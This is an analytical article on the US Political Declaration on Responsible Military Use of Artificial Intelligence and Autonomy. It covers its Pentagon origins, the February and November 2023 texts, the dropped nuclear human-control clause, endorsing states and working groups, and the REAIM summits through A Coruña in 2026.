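# The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy

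## Origins and the launch in The Hague, February 2023

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is a short set of guidelines on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use AI. The US State Department released the first text on 16 February 2023 at an international summit in The Hague and issued a revised text that November. More than 50 states have endorsed it.

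### Legal status and scope

A political declaration is a public promise by governments that lacks the legal force of a treaty. Steene and Jenks (2023) explain in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that this one neither changes an endorsing state's existing legal obligations nor adds new ones. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, and both men write openly to promote it, so their praise needs some discounting. Their account of its legal effect is more credible because it concedes a limit.

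An endorsing state undertakes to put the guidelines into practice, announce its commitment publicly, release "appropriate information" about how it carries them out, and continue discussions with the other endorsers. If it does none of this, it has broken its commitment, but other states gain no legal claim against it. With or without the Declaration, it is bound by the treaties it has joined and by the fundamental principles of international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in armed conflict), which bind every state as custom. The Declaration's call for AI to comply with humanitarian law therefore restates a duty that already exists under that law.

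The Declaration covers much more than weapons. It applies to "military AI capabilities", a term that Steene and Jenks insist is not a euphemism for AI-enabled weapons. These capabilities include payroll and accounting software, tools for recruiting and promoting personnel, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs used to advise commanders. In the Declaration, artificial intelligence means the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, and autonomy means a system operating without further human intervention after someone activates it.

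The declaration's broad scope reflects a goal the US government stated in a fact sheet that Steene and Jenks quote, which was to set norms that apply regardless of a system's function or the scale of its possible effects. Software that fires no weapons best illustrates the case for this breadth. A program that sifts surveillance data and proposes targets is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still orders the strike. But if the program mistakes civilians for fighters, and the officer has fallen into the habit of approving whatever it proposes (the guidelines call this automation bias), civilians can still die. A rule about weapons alone would not cover that program, or a promotion tool with an unintended bias against some group of soldiers.

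### The Pentagon's own rules

Most of the Declaration's content started as rules that the US Defense Department wrote for itself. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law, traces the line back to the department's 2018 AI strategy and to the five ethical principles it adopted in February 2020. The principles are brief:

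- **Responsible:** personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they build and use.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation.
- **Reliable:** each capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests it within those uses throughout its life.
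- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves.

NATO adopted a very similar list in 2021. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy, said the similarity was no accident (Clark, 2023, *DOD committed to ethical use of artificial intelligence*).

The other source, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, is older and covers only autonomy in weapon systems. Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued it in November 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted it, called the January 2023 version its first major update. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January, about three weeks before the launch in The Hague.

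The Directive categorizes weapon systems by whether the weapon or its operator picks the target. Its glossary, which the policy database AGORA reproduces in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further operator input. Some of these systems are "operator-supervised", meaning that an operator can stop them before the damage becomes unacceptable.

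A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets, or the specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do other tasks on its own, such as tracking and ranking possible targets, timing the shot and homing in. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not, so a weapon sent out to find and destroy any tank of a given type would be autonomous. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

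Autonomous weapons must pass senior review twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system. They check, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will keep its attacks within the time and area its operators intend or, if it can't, will break off or request instructions, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

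Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research, and the reviewers check whether the finished system has shown all this under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They also look for trained operators, a full legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A later version needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially.

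The Directive's senior review has sizeable exceptions. It does not apply to semi-autonomous weapons, to autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, or to operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships, or deployed drones by attacking incoming equipment rather than people. The Deputy Secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The Directive does not cover cyber capabilities or mines at all.

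The Directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human to approve each engagement, though people often believe otherwise. When the revision came out, Horowitz told reporters, "The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense). Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ a weapon. A second Congressional Research Service paper (2026) adds that a commander can judge the situation, decide to deploy the weapon, and then leave it to operate autonomously. The US government has called "appropriate" a deliberately flexible term, with no fixed level of judgment for every case.

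That flexibility makes the review process matter more, and outsiders can see little of it. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the 2012 policy. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Few weapons may have qualified, or the reviews may have stayed secret.

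The 2023 revision changed less than its timing might suggest. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change". It wrote the five AI principles into the Directive, added a working group to prepare cases for the senior reviewers, and updated the division of labour among Pentagon offices. The document grew from 15 pages to 24 without any major new limit on developing autonomous weapons, by Breaking Defense's account. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 has since ordered another review.)

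### The summit and its Call to Action

The declaration was launched at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), on 15 and 16 February 2023. The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit with South Korea as co-host, and some 2,000 delegates came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). The summit grew out of a different project, a treaty regulating autonomous weapons. A 2021 motion in the Dutch parliament had called on the government to work on such a treaty, as DutchNews noted in *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

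The summit itself produced the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), a statement of 25 points that is also non-binding. It is mostly about attitudes and future work, and it never uses the word "weapon". Its supporters acknowledge that they cannot fully foresee what military AI will do, say they will work to keep humans "responsible and accountable for decisions", and invite states to draw up national strategies and share what they learn. They also recognise that a military may fall behind if it adopts AI too slowly, and may cause accidental harm if it adopts AI too early, without enough testing. The text addresses companies and universities as well as governments.

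That modesty probably helped it attract a wide group. The official list from the Government of the Netherlands (2023) has 57 names, including China and the United States but not Brazil, India, Israel or South Africa. Press reports often give 60 or more, and the Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra, spoke of "more than 60 countries" (Hoekstra (2023), *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*), but the list is the better evidence.

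### The American launch

Bonnie Jenkins, the US Under Secretary of State for Arms Control and International Security, announced the Declaration at the end of the same conference. "We invite all states to join us in implementing international norms," she said, according to a Reuters report carried by Malay Mail (2023). The first text listed twelve practices. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* printed them almost word for word. Most of them closely resemble provisions in the Pentagon's rules.

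| Practice in the February 2023 text, shortened | Nearest Pentagon rule |
|---|---|
| 1. Take steps such as legal reviews to keep use within international law | Directive 3000.09: legal reviews |
| 2. Keep humans in control of actions critical to nuclear weapons decisions | None in the Directive or the five principles |
| 3. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications | Directive 3000.09: senior review |
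| 4. Adopt, publish and implement principles for military AI | The five principles themselves |
| 5. Exercise appropriate care, including appropriate human judgment | "Responsible"; Directive 3000.09 |
| 6. Minimize unintended bias | "Equitable" |
| 7. Make methods, data and documentation auditable | "Traceable" |
| 8. Train those who use AI or approve its use | "Traceable"; Directive 3000.09: operator training |
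| 9. Give each capability explicit, well-defined uses | "Reliable" |
| 10. Test throughout the life cycle and monitor systems that keep learning | "Reliable"; Directive 3000.09: testing after changes |
| 11. Build in the ability to detect problems and shut systems down | "Governable" |
| 12. Continue discussions, including on exports of military AI | None for the discussions; existing checks cover US arms sales |

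Apart from the nuclear clause, a conspicuous addition that the November revision dropped, the United States was asking other governments to accept, in general terms, practices it had already set for its own forces. This made the Declaration easy for Washington to support. It also gave other militaries something more specific than the Call to Action, with US practice as a worked example.

American officials said the declaration was meant to build norms. Jenkins spoke of "an obligation to create strong norms of responsible behavior" and hoped that the text "can be a focal point for international cooperation" (Corder, 2023, *US launches artificial intelligence military use initiative*). Vedant Patel, a State Department spokesman, said the aim was to begin building an international consensus and to guide how states develop and use military AI (Washington Examiner, *Artificial intelligence should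 not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*).

Restraint was only one of the United States' aims. Jenkins told the summit that the country approached military AI with "responsible speed", meaning that it wanted the technology's benefits along with safe and lawful conduct. The later fact sheet also included the goal of preserving states' ability to develop and use AI for defence. Horowitz added a competitive motive in June 2023, when he contrasted the Pentagon's published policies with those of less transparent rivals. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023) traced the initiative to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, where Washington opposed a binding treaty.

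The February text was written in the voice of "the endorsing States", but no state had yet endorsed it. MeriTalk, a trade outlet, wrongly reported that the State Department had unveiled it together with other endorsing nations. China has not endorsed the Declaration, though some secondary accounts list it as an endorser because they confuse the Declaration with the Call to Action, which China backed at the summit. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* reported that Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, welcomed the Declaration on the day of its launch but wanted to see support from beyond NATO and Washington's closest intelligence partners, especially from states at the front of AI development. The United States had still not announced any endorsing states when the American Society of International Law's note appeared at the end of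 October 2023, more than eight months after the launch.

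## The November 2023 text and the dropped nuclear clause

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the Declaration, according to Steene and Jenks. The United States had revised the text from The Hague in consultation with allies, and the states endorsed this new version. It is titled the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* and has a preamble, ten lettered measures, six commitments and a paragraph of definitions.

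All ten measures use "should", and the commitments use "will". An endorsing state therefore promises to carry out a list of recommendations, many of which depend on words such as "appropriate" that the state interprets for itself.

### Law and oversight: measures A to D

Under measure A, which sets no deadline, states should ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the Declaration's principles. The Pentagon did the equivalent in 2020 and NATO in 2021 by adopting their own AI principles. Steene and Jenks read the measure as a reminder that endorsing the Declaration means work inside defence organisations as well as a political statement.

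Under Measure B, states should take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of military AI within their obligations under international law. The American counterpart is the Pentagon's law of war program. Legal reviews are only an example, so a state could rely on other steps, and Steene and Jenks mention training and channels for reporting violations. States should also consider how AI might help them apply humanitarian law and protect civilians. Steene and Jenks take this to mean protection beyond what the law requires, though the measure only requires a state to consider such uses, not to adopt them.

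Under measure C, senior officials should "effectively and appropriately" oversee the development and deployment of AI with "high-consequence applications". Steene and Jenks give the senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as an example. Each state decides which applications count as high-consequence and how senior the officials must be. Steene and Jenks note that the measure covers development and deployment but not use, which they assign to measures B, E and G. Those measures concern legal compliance, care and training, and none gives senior officials the job of reviewing how troops use a fielded system.

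Measure D is close to a copy of existing rules. Under the Pentagon's "Equitable" principle, the department takes "deliberate steps" to minimize unintended bias. NATO's principle and measure D both use "proactive steps" instead. Steene and Jenks defend the word "minimize" because nobody can eliminate bias completely, and "unintended" because some bias is deliberate: an army short of air defence officers or linguists might want its promotion software to favour them. But the word "unintended" also means that measure D does not restrict bias that a state builds in on purpose, whatever the purpose, so any restriction would have to come from other law.

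### People and documentation: measures E to G

Measure E is probably the loosest of the ten. "Relevant personnel" should exercise "appropriate care" in developing, deploying and using military AI, which echoes the Pentagon's "Responsible" principle. The word "relevant" accounts for the different people who build, field and operate a system. Steene and Jenks explain "appropriate care" using a 2022 Pentagon strategy, in which it means considering risks from the start of a project and reducing them while still allowing development "at the pace the Department needs". In armed conflict, appropriate care also includes obeying the law of war.

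Measure F comes from the "Traceable" principle. Under it, the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a military AI system should be "transparent to and auditable by" the state's own relevant defence personnel. Steene and Jenks state explicitly that nobody outside the defence establishment benefits from this. A court, a parliamentary committee, an ally or the family of someone killed by mistake could not use measure F to request the records.

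Under measure G, states should train the people who use military AI or approve its use, which includes commanders as well as operators. The training should give them enough understanding of a system's abilities and limits to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to resist automation bias. Each state decides how much understanding is sufficient and how to check it.

### Uses, testing and safeguards: measures H to J

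Measures H and I split the Pentagon's "Reliable" principle in two. Under H, each capability should have explicit, well-defined uses and be designed for them. In the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), Dean, a senior arms control official, explained the concern that a military might buy an AI application and then use it for something its makers never designed it to do. The measure restricts improvised use but leaves each state to decide which uses to define.

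A defined use also gives testers something to test against. Under measure I, states should subject the safety, security and effectiveness of their systems to "appropriate and rigorous" testing across the whole life cycle. Steene and Jenks explain this phrase as a sliding scale, with harder tests where failure would do more damage. For systems that keep learning after delivery, states should make sure that critical safety features have not degraded.

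Measure J corresponds to "Governable". Under it, states should have appropriate safeguards against failure. Its examples are the ability to detect unintended consequences and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. Steene and Jenks do not appear to read this as a guarantee that a person can always step in. Their example of a safeguard is the automatic self-destruct system on a space-launch vehicle, which they prefer to manual monitoring because it reacts faster.

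The United States considered the ability to switch off a weapon good practice, but it and Britain opposed making it a legal requirement. Boulanin's *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* describes a May 2023 draft by the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which would have required those responsible for a weapon to be able to interrupt or disable it "where feasible". The American and British delegates objected that humanitarian law contains no such requirement and that the draft set a higher standard than applies to other weapons.

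### Commitments and definitions

The endorsing states undertake to do six things:

1. Implement the measures when developing, deploying or using military AI capabilities.
2. Make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about implementation.
3. Support other appropriate efforts to ensure responsible and lawful use.
4. Continue discussions among themselves on how to develop, deploy and use these capabilities responsibly and lawfully.
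5. Promote effective implementation, and refine the measures or add new ones.
6. Promote the measures to the rest of the world, including in other forums, "without prejudice" to related talks there.

Only the second commitment would let outsiders see whether a state has done anything, and the state decides what information is appropriate to release. The sixth matters to governments that also want a treaty on autonomous weapons, because they can endorse the Declaration without giving up that aim.

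The November text defines its terms tentatively. It acknowledges a range of interpretations and gives its own only as ways the terms "may be understood". It describes autonomy as "a spectrum" and allows for AI that steers a physical system or operates entirely in software. Its examples of what counts as AI include spotting patterns and making predictions. The February list of examples ended with "taking action", as quoted in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*. The November list ends with "generating recommendations", so the definition clearly covers software that only advises people.

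### A tool that recommends targets

The Declaration covers military AI capabilities, which include decision-support systems, as Vergun notes in *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*, a Pentagon news article. It would therefore apply to a program that scans drone video, marks possible artillery pieces and ranks them for a commander, who decides whether to strike.

At the design stage, the army would write down the program's purpose, such as finding artillery in open country with a particular camera (H). The developers would keep records that the army's own auditors can follow (F). They would also look for unintended bias (D). If all the training video came from one region, for example, the program might mistake another region's farm machinery for guns. Lawyers would probably review the project (B). A wrong recommendation could kill civilians, so the army could hardly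 deny that this is a high-consequence application, and a senior official should oversee its development and deployment (C). The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would not apply, because the program is not an autonomous weapon.

Testing would have to be rigorous, given the stakes, and match the conditions in the written purpose (I). If the program updates itself in the field, the army would need to check that its safety features, such as a block on marking hospitals, still work. If commanders later wanted to use it in a city, they would need a new statement of purpose, probably some redesign, and new tests.

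Training would cover the analyst who runs the program and the commander who approves the strikes (G). Both should know where it tends to fail, such as in bad light, and have practice in disagreeing with its results. When using it, they must obey humanitarian law (B) and take appropriate care (E), and the army should be able to notice a run of false identifications and shut the program off (J).

The declaration leaves open much of what determines whether such a tool is safe. Its measures set no acceptable error rate and no minimum time for the commander to look at each target. They also include no rule on whether she needs a second source of intelligence or may approve fifty recommendations at once. The army has no duty to investigate mistakes or publish them. If its commanders approved each strike within seconds, a critic could argue, I think rightly, that these were not "context-informed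 judgments". But the army could reply that it had trained its people and that their judgment was appropriate to the circumstances, and the text provides no way to settle the disagreement.

### From twelve practices to ten measures

The twelve February practices, as Inside Unmanned Systems printed them, map onto the November text as follows.

| February practice | November text | Change in wording |
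|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal reviews | B | "Effective" steps become "appropriate" ones; new sentence on protecting civilians |
| 2. Human control in nuclear decisions | None | Whole clause gone |
| 3. Senior oversight | C | No longer "all" high-consequence capabilities; adds "effectively and appropriately" |
| 4. Principles for military AI | A | No longer "publish"; now "these principles" |
| 5. Appropriate care | E | No longer "appropriate levels of human judgment" |
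| 6. Unintended bias | D | "Deliberate" steps become "proactive" |
| 7. Auditable methods | F | Adds transparency; names defence personnel as the audience |
| 8. Training | G | Adds automation bias |
| 9. Well-defined uses | H | None |
| 10. Testing | I | Monitoring of self-learning systems becomes one example of how to keep them safe |
| 11. Detecting problems and shutting down | J | Shut-off ability becomes an example; "serious failures" become "failures" |
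| 12. Continued discussions | Commitments 4 and 5 | No mention of exports |

The preamble also changed from the U.S. State Department's February wording, that the practices should apply "across the life cycle" of a system, to "at relevant stages throughout the life cycle". But while the February preamble mentioned only humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, the November one states more generally that military use of AI must comply with applicable international law, in peacetime as well.

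Depp (2024), in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*, attributes most of the edits to haggling over individual words. He judges every change except the removal of the nuclear clause to be either an improvement or exceedingly minor. Some are improvements, since automation bias deserved a mention and transparency adds something to auditability. But he reads "proactive" as a new emphasis on fixing bias before it appears, when the simpler explanation is that NATO already used the word. He also says the United States abandoned the pledge to continue discussions, but that pledge moved to the list of commitments.

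His verdict is too generous, because four of the edits loosen the text in important ways. States no longer need to publish their principles, and they no longer commit to discussing how the practices apply to the AI they export. Under the February text, states were to design every military AI system so that people could shut it down, but that ability is now one possible safeguard among others. The measure on care no longer includes "appropriate levels of human judgment", the central phrase of the Pentagon's own weapons policy. The text now addresses human judgment only through the training in measure G and a line in the preamble about a responsible human chain of command. Steene and Jenks's commentary does not mention any of these deletions.

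### Why the nuclear clause went

Practice 2 called on states to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. This goes further than requiring a person to give the launch order, because "informing" also covers the warning and intelligence systems leaders use to determine whether an attack is under way.

An incident from 1983 shows why that word matters. The Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system malfunctioned and falsely indicated incoming American missiles. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites the case as a warning about immature systems. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. A rule that required human control only over the final decision would leave a state free to automate Petrov's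 job of assessing the alarm.

The nuclear clause did not require Washington to change its policy, since, as Depp notes, its 2022 nuclear policy review contained similar language. Bonnie Jenkins was still promoting the clause on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in September 2023, weeks before it was dropped. According to VOA's *The Road to Responsible AI in the Military Arena*, she wanted countries to adopt it "even if they don't have nuclear weapons", because wide support would make it a real norm.

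Jenkins gave the official explanation for dropping the nuclear clause at the launch event on 13 November. According to *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), she said consultations with allies had suggested that AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion". Her explanation does not make clear why the allies were not ready.

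Depp writes that the clause was dropped because many of the signatories feared that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would help to legitimize them. He names no government and cites no source, so this is an inference, though a plausible one. The U.S. State Department's launch statement lists Austria and Ireland among the endorsers, and both are parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons. Britain and France had little reason to object, because they had already made the same pledge. But the objection cannot have been insurmountable, because more than 60 states, nearly all without nuclear weapons, accepted identical wording in Seoul ten months later.

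The United States, Britain and France were the only nuclear-armed states in the launch statement, and their own pledge still stood after the clause was dropped. But Washington lost the wider support that Jenkins had argued for.

### The nuclear pledge elsewhere

That pledge dates from July 2022, when the three governments submitted a working paper to a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The February text reused the pledge's wording. In the paper, the governments also promised procedures that would give leaders enough time to gather information and weigh their options in a crisis. That passage did not mention AI, but the promise is relevant to any system that would speed up a launch decision. In May 2024 Dean invited China and Russia to make a similar statement on human control.

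The clause returned in September 2024 in the Blueprint for Action, the outcome document of the second REAIM summit, in Seoul. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan count four nuclear-armed states among its supporters: France, Pakistan, Britain and the United States. Pakistan was the main gain, because in March of that year Depp had listed it among the nuclear-armed states that had made no statement on human control. China attended the summit but did not support the document. Fortune's headline, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), overstates what China turned down, since the Blueprint is non-binding and bans nothing. But GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported at the time that the White House had disclosed Beijing's refusal to commit to keeping nuclear decisions under human control.

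Two months later, at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping "stressed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the Chinese foreign ministry. This was a shift for China, which had stayed out of both the Declaration and the Blueprint. But the wording is narrower than the dropped clause, because it covers only the decision and not the actions that inform and execute it.

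By mid-2025, all of the five main nuclear powers but Russia had made some statement of this kind, according to participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025). The participants said there was no agreed understanding of what the statements mean in practice, and they knew of no process for assessing proposals to put more AI into nuclear command systems.

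Su, Wan and colleagues similarly concluded in October 2025 that states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. Some may take it to mean that a system waits for a person's approval, and others that a person watches and can intervene. Governments also define nuclear command and control differently. In China the term refers mainly to software for command systems, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and directing forces.

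On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it, and China and Pakistan abstained. None of the states that had accepted human control over their own nuclear weapons supported the resolution, though a vote against it does not withdraw that pledge.

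## Endorsing states, the plenary, the working groups and the record since

Support for the Declaration grew fastest at the start. Harris announced 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, and by 13 November there were 46, when the U.S. State Department listed 45 states alongside the United States. Some press reports, such as Wang's in the South China Morning Post, give 45 because they leave out the United States. A Pentagon news article reposted by the 315th Airlift Wing put the total at 47 soon afterwards. The total reached 51 in January 2024 and 54 on 20 March, so only eight governments joined in the four months after the launch event. The number may have risen since then.

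### Who joined and who stayed out

At the launch in The Hague, Lauren Kahn had hoped for support from beyond NATO and Washington's closest intelligence partners. The Declaration won some of that support, with endorsements from Japan, Singapore and South Korea as well as Britain, Canada, France and Germany. Depp also lists Libya and the Dominican Republic among the new signatories. Small militaries with little AI of their own broaden support for a norm, but their promises change little on the battlefield for now.

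Kahn had also wanted the states at the front of AI development to join. Several did, but China did not. India, Russia, Ukraine and Israel were also missing from the State Department's list in November 2023. The last three were fighting the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, where new AI tools are already in use, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

Four months later, Ukraine briefed the endorsing states on how it was putting the guidelines into practice, although it is unclear whether Ukraine had endorsed them by then or came as an observer.

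### The plenary in Maryland

That briefing took place at the first plenary of endorsing states, on 19 and 20 March 2024. The State and Defense Departments organised it with a research centre at the University of Maryland, and 161 representatives of 60 countries attended in person or online, according to the university's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI*. Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push* reported that 46 of the countries were endorsers, counting the United States, and 14 were observers. Eight endorsers therefore did not attend.

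American officials presented the meeting as the point where the Declaration would start to affect what armed forces do. Madeline Mortelmans, then acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, told Breaking Defense that the Declaration was "not just a piece of paper". She said Washington did not want to impose its standards on militaries with different institutions and levels of technology.

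The agenda relied heavily on the Pentagon's methods. Matthew Kuan Johnson, a Pentagon official, presented the Responsible AI Toolkit, a set of online materials that his office had made public in November 2023 to help project teams apply the Pentagon's AI principles as they build and test a system. Johnson said afterwards that allied nations had praised the decision to share so much of it, and that people now wanted processes, benchmarks and metrics to show that they follow the principles. He designed the toolkit, so he is not a neutral source on its reception. But he was right about the gap in the Declaration, which contains no metrics.

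Unintended bias came up repeatedly. According to the University of Maryland's account, a biased system might discriminate by sex, race or religion, or it might misidentify people who are not fighting, with deadly results. Congressman Ted Lieu, who co-chaired a House of Representatives task force on AI, said that the most advanced models are opaque even to their developers. This limits what the measure on auditable methods and documentation (F) can achieve, because an army can keep perfect records of a model's training data and test results and still be unable to explain why the model marked a particular truck as a missile launcher.

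South Korea, the Netherlands and Ukraine were among the other governments that reported on the policies and practices they were developing to implement the guidelines.

The meeting was private. Mallory Stewart, the assistant secretary of state who opened it, considered this an advantage because governments could tell one another about the problems they were having. At the UN, by contrast, every country discusses every subject, and the REAIM summits include activists and other outsiders. Officials probably do speak more freely in private, but outsiders have to take the results largely on trust.

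### The three working groups

The plenary set up three working groups to spend a year on the details before a second conference in 2025. Together, the groups took on nine of the ten measures.

| Group | Leaders | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | Well-defined uses (H), testing (I), safeguards against failure (J) |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | Appropriate care (E), auditable methods and documentation (F), training (G) |
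| Oversight | Austria | Legal reviews (B), senior oversight (C), unintended bias (D) |

The remaining measure, A, under which states should get their armed forces to adopt the principles, has no working group of its own. It may have seemed too general to need one, or each government may have preferred to handle it domestically.

The United States took on the most technical measures, where Mortelmans thought it had a "particular comparative advantage". Stewart argued that even the simplest of them, defining what a system is for, is easy to get wrong. She noted that courts had fined lawyers for filing briefs written with ChatGPT that cited invented cases. The lawyers had treated a program that produces plausible text as a legal database, and an officer under pressure could misuse a military system in much the same way.

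Austria, which is militarily neutral, led its group alone. It is also among the governments that want a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, so its willingness to lead suggests that at least one supporter of a treaty saw the Declaration as useful in the meantime.

### After the plenary

It is unclear whether the second conference took place or what the groups produced, but the sponsors continued to promote the process. A UN Web TV listing for a 72-minute side event, *Delivering Concrete Solutions*, describes "expert-level exchanges", shared best practices and capacity-building, which here means helping less experienced militaries acquire the skills and procedures they need. The listing shows that diplomats met and discussed the Declaration, but it doesn't name any military that changed a procedure.

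The best clue to what happened next is a passing phrase from Horowitz and Kahn, who suggested in February 2026 that the REAIM summits might absorb some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration. Their wording implies that the work had stopped or at least shrunk a great deal, though they do not say when. Horowitz ran the relevant Pentagon policy office when the Declaration came out, and Kahn has followed it since its first day. Both favour this kind of cooperation, so they had no motive to write it off early.

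Evidence that the Declaration had changed practice would be something like a procurement rule, a training course or a test standard that an endorsing state adopted because of it. The briefings in Maryland come closest, but they were private and concerned policies still in development. The Pentagon's toolkit is public, but it implements principles that the department had adopted in 2020, so it would presumably exist without the Declaration.

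The Declaration's influence is harder to judge in Britain's case. The current version of the defence ministry's AI policy, Joint Service Publication 936, dates from 13 November 2024, exactly a year after the launch event. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, summarises the policy's standard as "appropriate human oversight". Measure A calls for this kind of internal rule. But Britain had also accepted NATO's AI principles in 2021, two years before it endorsed the Declaration, and those principles were reason enough to write such a policy.

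The same problem arises for most of the NATO members on the list. A state with no earlier principles, such as Bahrain or the Dominican Republic, would provide better evidence if it wrote its first military AI policy after endorsing the Declaration.

### From Seoul to A Coruña

In Seoul in September 2024, under President Biden, the United States joined about 60 states in supporting the second REAIM summit's Blueprint for Action. It declined to sign *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. China did not sign either, making this the first REAIM document without either of the two leading AI powers. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, Reuters, 2026) reports that only 35 of the 85 states present accepted the document at the summit. The number had risen to 40 by 26 February, according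 to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), and a later list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names.

The document's content can hardly explain the American refusal. By Waldersee's account, its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, robust testing, and training for personnel. States should also share information about their national oversight, but only "where consistent with national security", which lets a reluctant state share little. The United States had asked other governments to accept most of this in its own Declaration.

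Several attendees told Reuters that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign anything jointly. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear accepting them while their adversaries do not. RSIS adds that the summit was delayed from the second half of 2025 and lost momentum in the meantime. These are explanations for the low turnout in general, not Washington's own account of its decision.

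The United States does not appear to have said publicly what it now thinks of the Declaration. It does not seem to have withdrawn its endorsement, and the non-binding text has no procedure that would force it to reaffirm or withdraw. Of the other working group leaders, Austria, Canada and Portugal are on the Spanish ministry's list, but Bahrain, like the United States, is not.

Commentators differ more in emphasis than in substance about what this means. In 2024 Depp called the Declaration a blueprint for a growing consensus that would lead to safer and more stable use of military AI. Two years later, Horowitz and Kahn wrote that international cooperation was floundering while armed forces adopted AI with "a patchwork of haphazard policies" or none at all. They wanted middle powers to carry on regardless of how far the United States and China took part, since it was the Netherlands and South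 Korea that had started the REAIM process.

RSIS agrees that middle powers could sustain the summits but is less hopeful that they will. States left three of an expert commission's five core recommendations out of the A Coruña text: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, and a network of experts to help build capacity. The forum and network would have done roughly the work that Horowitz and Kahn hoped REAIM would take over from the Declaration. The summit also ended with no indication of whether there would be another or who would host it.

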